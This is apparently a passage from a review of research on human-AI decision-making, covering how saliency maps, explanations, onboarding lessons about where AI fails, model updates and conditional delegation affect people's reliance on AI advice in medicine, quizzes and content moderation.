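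*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at each patient's chest X-ray and test results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

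Each clinician was due to see nine patients. The first two came without AI advice. For the next six, a model rated the likelihood of the diagnoses. Three of these ratings came from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The trade publication The Hospitalist reports that the last patient came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see each rating with a heatmap that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The other 231 saw only the ratings.

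| Advice | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with highlights | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | -11.3 (-15.5 to -7.2) |
| Biased model with highlights | 63.9% | -9.1 (-13.2 to -4.9) |

The biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Each clinician made nine judgements with it, three for each of three patients, so the drop means about one more wrong judgement per clinician. The highlights recovered 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from -2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues therefore found no significant protection, but their data are compatible with the highlights undoing more than half of the harm or making it slightly worse.

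The comparison between clinicians with and without highlights is the most reliable part of the trial, because they were randomly assigned to the two groups. Everyone saw the baseline patients first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the changes from baseline. Neither is likely to explain the drop in accuracy with the biased models, since accuracy rose with the standard model in the same set of six patients.

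Some of the highlights were strong clues. For patients over 80, they could fall on areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia.

### What a highlight shows

These heatmaps are also called saliency maps. One method calculates how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with a neural network's final score and divides it among the units in the previous layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

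One common version divides twice the score among the units that raised it, in proportion to their strengths, and divides the negative of the score among the units that lowered it, so the shares still add up to the score. For example, if the score is 0.9, two units raised it with strengths of 3 and 1, and a third lowered it, the first two get 1.35 and 0.45 and the third gets -0.9. The finished map shows pixels with positive totals in red and those with negative totals in blue.

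The map shows which parts of the X-ray affected the rating. If the ribs of an 85-year-old are red, the clinician can see that they raised the pneumonia rating, but not whether the model responded to bone density, the edge of a rib or something else in the same place, or whether it does this with every patient. To discover the age bias, the clinician would have to infer that the model was responding to bone density, that bone density was indicating age, and that age affects the ratings of other patients too. Even then, they would only have learned to ignore the rating, and the patient might still have pneumonia.

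Most of the students who saw LIME's explanations of the husky classifier did discover a general fault from the highlights, because they noticed the snow. But the researchers had asked them whether they trusted the classifier, while the clinicians had to diagnose patients and saw the biased advice for only three patients.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) measured how much people learn about an image classifier from saliency maps. For each of 14 new pictures, 64 participants with technical backgrounds saw 12 similar examples with the classifier's results and predicted whether it would detect a cat or a horse. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of the examples.

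People with maps correctly predicted 60.7% of the classifier's results, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = .045). Participants did worst when the classifier was wrong. Even with maps, they correctly predicted the result for 43.8% of the animals it missed and 49.2% of its false alarms, which is no better than chance. The researchers caution that they did not design the study to compare types of mistake. They also chose pictures of medium difficulty for the classifier, so the figures don't apply to easy cases.

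The maps drew people's attention to features that a map can highlight, such as ears or legs. These made up 84% of the features that participants with maps thought the classifier used, compared with 55% among those without maps. Contrast and brightness can also affect a classifier, but a map can't highlight them because they are properties of the whole picture. Maps are also nearly blank when the classifier misses an animal, because they show only the evidence it found. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend adding a global measure, such as how much stripes in general matter to the label "zebra".

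### Explanations that persuade

An explanation may also make wrong advice more convincing, which earlier studies could easily miss. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight studies in which explanations improved people's decisions, but in all of them the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the explanation.

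Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as people working alone. Crowd workers judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. It always showed a recommendation with a confidence percentage. Some participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for a law answer. About 100 people completed each version, and they learned after every answer whether it was right.

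On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when highlights explained the recommendation. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. But on beer reviews and law questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The average doesn't show these opposite effects. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a one-point gain on those would cancel out a loss of about five points on the other eight.

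Better explanations did not solve the problem. One of the researchers picked out convincing phrases in the reviews by hand. Of the people who saw these phrases on beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but they were no more accurate. For the law questions, a researcher wrote an argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, in the style of a test-preparation book, so a participant who got wrong advice also got a competent argument for it.

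The researchers also tried presenting the case for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its uncertain recommendations less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to find the right answer themselves, and they saw no counterargument to the AI's most confident mistakes.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation of its choice were 5 points more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. In a sample of participants' comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered law questions.

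Some participants also formed a simple functional model of the AI and applied it to one output at a time. Of the 90 people in that sample who mentioned using the AI's confidence, 24 described a cut-off, such as accepting anything above 85%.

The clinicians' results differ from the crowd workers'. When the advice was biased, the clinicians were slightly more accurate with highlights than without, so the trial gives no sign that highlights made bad advice more persuasive. The ratings swayed them even without highlights. Bansal and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to experts and high-stakes decisions.

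The researchers in the apartment-price study and Bansal and colleagues both suggest showing the AI's answer only after people have given their own. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* uses this order. Doctors look at 20 chest X-rays and say whether each shows a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). They then see the AI's marks on the same image and say whether they would order a CT scan. Every doctor sees the marks, so the design can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the AI's verdict.

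*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a simulation with a newer system, has the same limit. Doctors interviewed virtual patients, played by a version of GPT-4o, with or without help from an AI assistant. The researchers expected the assistant to make diagnoses more accurate but also to lead doctors to submit more of its wrong suggestions. Comparing help with no help can test both predictions, but it can't show what an explanation adds.

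### Explanations that make checking easier

The best defense of local explanations is that most experiments used ones that save the user no work. To check whether the highlighted words in a review represent it fairly, a person has to read the whole review, which is the original task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits and follow the AI blindly when checking isn't worth the effort.

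In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions, it also drew its route on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the drawn route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In the first experiment, the drawn route reduced overreliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares. It made no clear difference in small mazes of 10 by 10, where people could easily find the exit themselves. The researchers had also predicted a benefit in mazes of 25 by 25, but did not find one.

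The second experiment presented the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". People who got the list followed more wrong suggestions than those who saw the line. Further analysis found no difference between getting the list and getting no explanation. Both versions described the same route, so people evidently needed the information in a form they could check quickly. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

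People also checked more when they were offered a larger bonus. A bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze led to less overreliance than a bonus of one cent. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments with poorly paid crowd workers, though the clinicians who followed biased advice were judging cases from their own profession.

Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves a single decision only as far as it helps the person verify the answer. They compare a maze to hard computer science problems whose solutions take very long to find but are quick to check. When explanations make answers this easy to verify, even a bad AI is useful. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time alone and an AI is right only 10% of the time, but the person can always tell when the AI is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and works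 out the rest, which gives an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and each time people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification, and 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, did show one, but people did just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence. The split is this clear partly because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. A stronger test would classify the explanations before the results were known.

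The same kind of explanation can be enough to verify one answer but not another. A drawn route proves that an exit can be reached, but not that it is the nearest of three. Fok and Weld expect people to need the shortest route to each exit to check that. Similarly, a highlighted sentence in a trustworthy encyclopedia can establish where Einstein was born, but one highlighted in a film review isn't enough to tell whether the reviewer liked the film.

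By this standard, a highlight on an X-ray is useful when the hard part is finding something. A doctor who has overlooked a thin rim of air beside the lung can look at the marked spot and see it. A highlight is less helpful for telling pneumonia from heart failure, because the doctor still has to interpret the shadow after finding it. Fok and Weld describe two ways in which explanations fail in such cases. The AI may give a plausible reason for a wrong diagnosis, for example by highlighting a cloudy part of the lung when the cloudiness has another cause. Or it may give a bad reason for a correct diagnosis, for example by highlighting bone in an old patient who does have pneumonia. A doctor who rejects the advice because of that highlight will reject a correct diagnosis.

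Fok and Weld limit their rule to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's abilities over time. They also describe how such understanding can guide a decision. Photographers override automatic exposure in snow because they know it goes wrong there. Someone who knows that an AI hardly ever raises false alarms can accept its positive results and check only the negative ones.

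### What pathologists asked to know

Pathologists asked for this kind of knowledge. For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted much more than the reasons for each prediction. They compared the AI to a colleague giving a second opinion, someone whose standards and habits they would know. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (2021), a follow-up by the same group, sorts their requests into four subjects.

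| Subject | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Abilities and limits | How well does it handle crushed tissue? |
| Information it uses | Does it know the patient's history? |
| Medical point of view | Whose diagnoses did it learn from, and does it tend to grade cancers as too severe or too mild? |
| Design objective | Did its makers care more about missed cancers or about false alarms? |

The group then prepared slides for 20 pathologists who would grade biopsies with and without the AI over eight weeks. The usual accuracy figures were little help, because pathologists didn't know how often they made mistakes themselves on the same kinds of tissue. An analysis found that the model was particularly good at telling the mildest grade of cancer from the next one up, which general pathologists tended to confuse by grading too high. The group therefore used the slides to advise pathologists who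 were unsure between grades 1 and 2 to consider the AI's suggestion carefully if it was grade 1.

Pathologists rated this advice as the most useful part of the slides. It states a general fact about the model and its users in a way that a doctor can apply to a single biopsy. The slides could also prepare users for mistakes that no human would make, such as marking half of a gland as cancer and the other half as healthy.

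With the AI's help, the pathologists graded more like specialists and saved time. But they had all seen the slides, so the study doesn't show how much the slides contributed. The crowd workers who preferred the handpicked highlights also show that what people ask for is weak evidence of what will help them.

Developers also can't tell users general facts about a model that they haven't discovered themselves. When pathologists asked about crushed tissue, the developers couldn't answer because nobody had labelled which images contained it. They later labelled such cases, which helped them improve both the model and the slides. If a hospital knew that its model overestimated the likelihood of pneumonia in everyone over 80, it would probably have the model repaired instead of warning the staff. Highlights are most needed for faults that nobody has found yet, but in the trial they didn't reliably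 help clinicians notice a fault.

Jabbour and colleagues did not tell any group of clinicians about the bias in advance, so it is unknown whether one sentence about patients over 80 would have protected them better than the highlights did. Other researchers have tested teaching people where a system tends to fail, but on different tasks.

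## Lessons on where an AI system fails

A user who knows which inputs an AI gets wrong (its error boundary) can decide which outputs to accept without knowing how the AI produced them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can learn this boundary from experience and which boundaries are easiest to learn.

### An assembly line with an unreliable adviser

Workers hired online played a game in which objects of different shapes, colours and sizes moved along an assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended a verdict, defective or not. Accepting the recommendation earned the worker 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Pressing a "compute" button instead gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only for kinds of object on which Marvin was right more than 80% of the time (at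 80%, the expected gain is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents).

The platform generated the rule for defects at random, so nobody could learn to spot them. The only way to earn money was to learn when Marvin was wrong. In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle. One worker noticed the failures on small red circles, then made mistakes on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes before round 45. On average, workers got closer to the best possible score as they played.

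Scores were lower when Marvin had two separate weaknesses, such as red squares and small circles, than when it had one. They also tended to fall when the objects had more visible features, since there were more patterns to consider. But scores rose when a single weakness had more conditions, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific.

The boundary also had to be consistent. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects in its weak group and never elsewhere, workers found it harder to learn when to trust it, but they still improved. When it failed on 85% of the weak group and 15% of everything else, only about half of the workers made the best choice in a typical round, and practice hardly helped. The payoffs may have added to the difficulty. Accepting Marvin's verdict on an object outside the weak group was still the best choice, but it now earned 1 cent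 on average instead of 4. Workers who followed the right rule lost 16 cents on about one in seven of these objects.

Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. They probably also excluded some who tried and failed, so the results make learning look easier than it was. Workers found out after every choice whether it was right, which is rare in real jobs.

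A user who knows where an AI fails may be able to prevent the failure as well as override the AI. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game with AIs that the researchers had rigged to fail in particular situations. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure the enemies out of that corner and keep using the AI.

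### When a better AI makes a worse team

How much a person gains from knowing where an AI fails depends on how accurate the person is on those cases. Suppose 80% of cases are type A, which an AI gets right 98% of the time, and 20% are type B, which it gets right 60% of the time. A person working alone is right 80% of the time on both types. If the person always follows the AI, their accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60% = 90.4%. If they follow it on type A but use their own judgment on type B, their accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 80% = 94.4%.

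Now the developers release an update that is less accurate on type A and much more accurate on type B.

| | Old AI | Updated AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on type A | 98% | 94% |
| AI's accuracy on type B | 60% | 89% |
| Person follows every answer | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| Person overrides the AI on type B | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The new AI is 2.6 points more accurate on its own, but the accuracy of a person who keeps the old habit drops from 94.4% to 91.2%. Learning about the change would recover only part of the loss, because the best rule for the new AI is to follow it everywhere, which gives 93.0%. The person could do better with the old AI because most of its mistakes were on cases that the person could handle.

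Bansal and colleagues found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, also from 2019, that a more accurate update can hurt a team's performance if it conflicts with what users have learned. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, compatibility is at most 96.5%. Even at that level, the newly wrong cases include at least 4% of type A, where the person has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers train updates to avoid new errors of this kind and sometimes accept a slightly less accurate model whose errors are easier to learn.

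*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) also concludes that a more capable AI can make a team less accurate. According to the paper, the result depends on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's and on how the person combines the two. Help from an AI raised workers' accuracy by 21 points, although they gave it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In a simulation, better-calibrated trust added about 2.6 points for a strong AI and almost nothing for a weak one. Teaching people when to trust an AI may therefore help little if the AI is weak.

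### Choosing examples to teach

Learning from experience means making mistakes first, and some of these may be expensive. Onboarding, a period of training before people start using a system, is meant to prevent them. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, built theirs around a few well-chosen examples. They assume that a person facing a new case follows the lessons of similar examples they remember, and otherwise falls back on habit. Their program chooses the examples as follows:

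1. For each case in a set with known answers, it calculates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.
2. It looks for the example, and the size of the neighbourhood around it, that would prevent the most mistakes if the person applied the lesson to the whole neighbourhood.
3. It adds that example to the lessons and repeats the search, allowing for what the earlier lessons already cover.

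If all cases in each neighbourhood call for the same decision, this procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement that the best possible set of examples would bring. Suppose that habit leads to 20 mistakes in 100 cases and the best set would reduce them to 10. The program's set would then leave at most about 13.7. But this guarantee holds for the imagined learner, and real people may generalise differently.

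The researchers tested the lessons with 150 crowd workers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 had nine lessons. In each, they answered a question, saw the correct answer and the AI's, compared two contrasting examples from the edge of the neighbourhood, and wrote a rule for when to use the AI. They then answered 15 new questions, and could hand any of them to the AI without seeing its answer. Another group of 50 had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding.

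| Average score out of 100, based on words shared with the correct answer | Taught | Untaught |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions people handed to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

The taught group did no better overall. They were better at recognising which questions to answer themselves, but they more often handed questions to the AI when it was wrong. The comparison is uneven because untaught workers could check the AI's answer against the passage. Those who had already found the same answer could also press the AI button to save effort, which would have raised their score on those questions.

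Only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote down the right lessons, such as "AI is bad at soccer". Others wrote rules that were too broad or irrelevant. Those with the right lessons scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest, but they may have been more careful readers. A third group of 50 studied examples chosen with LIME and got less help in generalising from them. Only 14 of this group wrote the right lessons.

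### Putting the lessons into words

Since half the learners had drawn the wrong lesson, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, wrote the lessons for them. Their method, IntegrAI, looks for regions where people's existing habits do the most harm, which are not necessarily where the AI performs worst. People can also write such lessons themselves, as content moderators did in another experiment.

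Suppose that in a region of 100 images, the AI gets 90 right and people alone get 60 right. If untrained people use the AI's answer for a random fifth of the images, they get about 66 right (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60). Teaching them to rely on the AI there could add up to 24 correct answers. A lesson adds nothing in a region where the AI is nearly always wrong but people already ignore it.

IntegrAI works in five steps:

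1. Researchers record how accurate people are alone and when they choose to use the AI.
2. A neural network converts each image or text into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar lists. The program searches these for regions where a different habit would prevent many mistakes, avoiding regions that are too small, too large or too mixed.
3. A language model compares 15 cases from inside a region with five from outside and writes a description.
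4. The program finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst. The language model uses these to revise the description, and the step repeats.
5. Learners try a case from each region and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the description and the advice, and later repeat any lessons they got wrong.

The fourth step can catch details that the language model missed. For one region of empty highways at night, the first description mentioned the highway, the darkness and the weather, but not the lack of cars. A counterexample showing a busy city street at night led to a description of a "clear and uncongested highway".

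The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. In the first task, people looked at 20 blurred road photographs and decided whether each contained a traffic light. In the second, they answered 15 exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some people also saw on-screen advice about whether to use the AI for each case.

| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
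|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, lessons and on-screen advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI and on-screen advice only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points compared with using the AI without lessons (p = .042). This gain was in addition to any benefit from a card that everyone read beforehand, which gave the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy in some categories, such as 62% for photographs with one to four traffic lights.

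Another group, whose lessons used regions found by a different method and had no descriptions, scored 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues note that this wasn't a significant improvement, and take it as a sign that their own lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. But the difference between 82.6% and 80.4% is not significant either (p is about .25), so it is unclear whether the descriptions and the new way of finding regions added anything.

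The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. The AI had far more knowledge than the participants, and its one-sentence explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people may already have had enough warning. On-screen advice without lessons seemed to lower accuracy by about 5 points and add 6 seconds per question, though the drop in accuracy was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .10).

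### Warnings beside the doubtful cases

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) also showed people information as they made each decision, but only for cases where the AI was weak. Their descriptions were short statements such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Repairing a known weakness can require a lot of new data and cause failures elsewhere. Cabrera and colleagues see the descriptions as useful until developers can repair it.

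The study had 225 participants, split among three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had a simulated AI and 25 had the AI with descriptions. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but in the two groups of items where it was weak, it was right on two of five and one of five.

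People with the AI and descriptions were more accurate than people working alone on reviews (by about 14 points) and birds (by about 8). But they were not significantly more accurate in any task than people who had the AI without descriptions. So the claim in the paper's summary that descriptions "can significantly improve" teams depends on comparing them with people who had no AI. On satellite images, people were already right about 90% of the time, and neither form of help made a significant difference.

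The description helped most clearly with two woodpecker species that the AI often confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the description prevented this. Because it named both species, it also showed people what to do.

The description listed the AI's accuracy as 20% on hotel reviews with more than three exclamation marks. There were only two possible answers, so participants could have been right 80% of the time by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Yet the descriptions did not significantly improve participants' accuracy on these reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. People may need explicit instructions on when to override the AI, as well as accuracy figures.

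Descriptions did not affect how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. People's accuracy on reviews rose by about 0.6 points with each item they completed, so some may have needed practice to use the warnings.

### Practice and first impressions

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compares reading about an AI with practising alongside it. Sixty people, nearly all regular video game players, searched a map for hostile targets together with an AI-controlled aircraft. One group first read a six-page document about the AI, another flew a practice round with it, and a third learned only the commands. The AI followed fixed rules, and its aircraft could survive more damage than the player's, so players had good reason to send it into danger.

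Readers of the document adopted such strategies fastest, but they played too cautiously to get high scores. People who had practised worked out much of the same information by watching, and were more willing to take risks, though they felt they understood the AI's internal workings less well. In interviews, 23 participants said knowing how the AI made decisions was valuable, and 13 mentioned its strengths and weaknesses. Most found the formulas in its decision rules too complex to use during play. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and time to explore.

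*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) goes further and recommends showing people where the AI has succeeded and failed, subject by subject, while they work with it. In its experiment, teams of people and AIs answered 81.7% of questions correctly, compared with slightly more than a third for people alone. People rarely overruled their AI teammates, and only 7.7% of final answers differed from both answers the AIs had proposed. A running record could also show the effects of an update, unlike a document written beforehand. But early results can mislead, because an AI that is right on 60% of type B cases has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four of the first five right.

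Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* that early luck of this kind can have lasting effects. In their study, 110 students checked whether kitchen staff followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards, using an AI tool that searched videos for particular activities. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. About half the students began with the tool's strengths and the others with its weaknesses.

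People who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules, but they underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at. People who saw the strengths first judged those strengths more accurately but seem to have relied on the tool too much. Order accounted for only about 6% of the variation in each measure and made no significant difference to how well people estimated the tool's weaknesses.

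About half the students also saw local explanations, which showed the video segments and detected objects behind each result. The explanations did not reduce mistakes or remove the effect of order. They made students more confident when predicting the tool's output, but both groups predicted correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A course that shows only failures might therefore prevent overreliance but lead people to neglect a good system. In the example with two types of case, a person who ignored the old AI completely would be right 80% of the time, compared with 90.4% for someone who followed it blindly. Nourani and colleagues suggest starting with strengths and occasionally showing an error with an explanation of why it happened, but they didn't test this. The traffic-light lessons covered both regions where people should rely on the AI and regions where they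 shouldn't. People who took these lessons used the AI's answer for 25.5% of photographs, compared with 16.5% for people who didn't.

### Time, forgetting and undiscovered failures

Learning the lessons and acting on them both take time. The nine lessons about Wikipedia questions lengthened the session from 10 to 20 minutes. In the example, overriding the old AI on type B means doing one case in five without its help to avoid a mistake in one case in 25. That may be worthwhile in a hospital but not when sorting holiday photographs.

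It is also unclear how long people remember the lessons. Mozannar and colleagues tested the people answering questions right after the teaching, when the notes these participants had written were still on the screen. Cabrera's participants had nothing to memorise, because the descriptions appeared next to the relevant items. But users who constantly see warnings may start to ignore them, so Cabrera and colleagues advise developers to describe only weaknesses that are common or have serious consequences.

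Undiscovered failures are harder to deal with. IntegrAI excludes very small regions, so it won't produce lessons about rare errors. It also had trouble recovering regions that the researchers had planted in simulated data. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match, it scored between 0.02 and 0.17 on three datasets. The other methods did about as badly.

Lessons may not help with cases they don't cover. In the earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, workers who had lessons scored 70.9 on topics the lessons didn't cover, and workers who had no lessons scored 72.9 on the same topics. Few questions were on these topics, so each average is uncertain by about 10 points.

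Real systems may also lack a boundary that can be taught. Mozannar and colleagues first examined one of the best real models for the task in that experiment and found only a few small regions of error, which was one reason they simulated an AI with obvious weaknesses instead. If a system's remaining mistakes are scattered, its users are in much the same position as the workers whose Marvin could fail on any kind of object, and those workers hardly improved with practice.

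## Content moderators shown both kinds of explanation

The lessons in these experiments depended on researchers who had already found an AI's weak spots. Volunteer forum moderators usually have no such help. A classifier they adopt to detect toxic comments was probably trained on another site's comments, so they have to find out for themselves where it works on their forum. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can do this and whether local or global explanations help.

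### Rules for trusting a classifier

A busy forum receives more comments than its moderators can read, so they can't check a classifier's decision on each one. On Reddit, moderators can use a tool called AutoModerator to delete or report every comment that contains certain words. Such a rule treats an insult and a friendly use of the same word alike. Leaving everything to a classifier can be worse. When Lai and colleagues ran a version of their classifier on a Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments.

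Conditional delegation is a compromise between the two. Moderators still write word rules, but each rule now specifies a group of comments on which they trust the classifier. Under the rule "stupid", the system reports a comment only if it contains "stupid" and the classifier labels it toxic. It takes no action on comments that match no rule.

Lai and colleagues mainly measured precision, the share of reported comments that really are toxic. Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 comments are toxic, and that a classifier flags 80% of the toxic comments and 10% of the harmless ones. On its own, it reports 800 toxic and 900 harmless comments, so its precision is 800/1,700, or 47%. Now suppose that 100 comments contain "stupid" and half of them are toxic. A manual rule reports all 100, with a precision of 50%. A delegation rule reports only those the classifier flags, which are 40 toxic comments and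 5 harmless ones, with a precision of 89%. But it catches 40 toxic comments instead of 800, so moderators need many rules, or rules with common words.

Common words can lower the precision of a whole set of rules. Suppose that "hate" occurs in 400 other comments, of which 80 are toxic. The classifier flags 64 of the toxic ones and 32 of the harmless ones, a precision of 67%. The average precision of the two rules is 78%, but their combined precision is 74% (104 toxic comments out of 141 flagged), because the rule for "hate" accounts for most of the flagged comments.

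### What the explanations did

Lai and colleagues recruited 240 crowd workers. Half wrote rules for Wikipedia comments, the kind on which the classifier had trained, and half for Reddit comments, which were unfamiliar to it. Everyone could search for a word and read the comments that contained it, but nobody saw the correct labels. The researchers divided the workers into four groups for each site:

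- The manual group wrote rules of the AutoModerator kind and saw nothing from the classifier.
- The second group saw the classifier's label for each comment.
- The third group also saw the words behind each toxic label, a local explanation.
- The fourth group saw all of this and a list of the 15 words that the classifier used most often on that site, a global explanation.

The classifier consisted of two copies of BERT, an early language model. The first selected and highlighted some of the words in a comment, and the second labelled the comment using only those words. This makes the highlighted words a sounder local explanation than most post-hoc ones.

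Participants had to write at least ten rules. They earned 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones. The researchers excluded six people who had misjudged at least two of the four practice comments.

Delegation rules were more precise than the classifier alone on both sites (p < .001), and more precise than manual rules on Wikipedia. The classifier was especially useful there with ordinary words such as "you", because it could usually tell a personal attack from a neutral remark.

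On Reddit, delegation had no advantage over manual rules. The classifier was much less accurate there, and even a very strict setting would have produced about two false alarms for every three correct reports. A few slurs were also such reliable signs of toxicity that moderators could report every comment containing them.

Neither explanation made the rules more precise. People who had the word list wrote rules faster than those who saw only labels (p = .031), but about as fast as the manual group. On Reddit, the word-list group's rules had lower combined precision than those of the labels-only group (p = .028) and the manual group (p = .004). Average precision was about the same in all four groups (p = .864), so common words like "hate" in the example probably caused the lower combined precision.

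Lai and colleagues suspect that people copied words from the list without checking how the classifier handled them. Only six of the 15 words listed for Reddit picked out comments on which the classifier was more precise than usual. "Idiot" was not one of the six, but it was among the ten most popular Reddit rules only in the group with the list. The researchers' own example, a common swearword that people also use without malice, is less convincing because about 59% of people made it a rule both in the group with the list and in the group that saw only labels.

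The bonus also encouraged people to choose common words, since a frequent word with mediocre precision could earn more than a rare, reliable one. This can't fully explain the lower precision, because on Reddit the rules from the group with the list also scored worse than manual rules on the measure used to set the bonus. Even so, neither explanation significantly changed how people rated their confidence in their rules or their understanding of the classifier.

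### A weak test of mental models

A delegation rule is a guess about where the classifier makes errors, so writing one could reveal what a person knows about the classifier, but people could also do well without knowing anything about it. In the example, the classifier flagged 80% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones, whether or not they contained "stupid". Precision was higher for comments with that word only because half of them were toxic, compared with a tenth of all comments. Anyone who knows a few insults can write rules that raise precision in this way.

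We also can't tell from this experiment whether a global explanation would have done better or worse by itself, because no group saw the word list without the highlights.

The list was also a limited global explanation, because it showed which words the classifier used but not where it made mistakes. "You" was on the list because the classifier often relied on it, but a moderator couldn't learn from this how often the classifier was wrong about comments containing the word. To show that, the list would need to give the precision for each word, similar to the accuracy figures in the lessons on where an AI fails. Moderators rarely have enough labelled comments to calculate this, so Lai and colleagues suggest using the classifier's confidence instead. They also expect real moderators to write better rules than crowd workers, since moderators know their forum and usually have records of past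 decisions.

### Agents that play games

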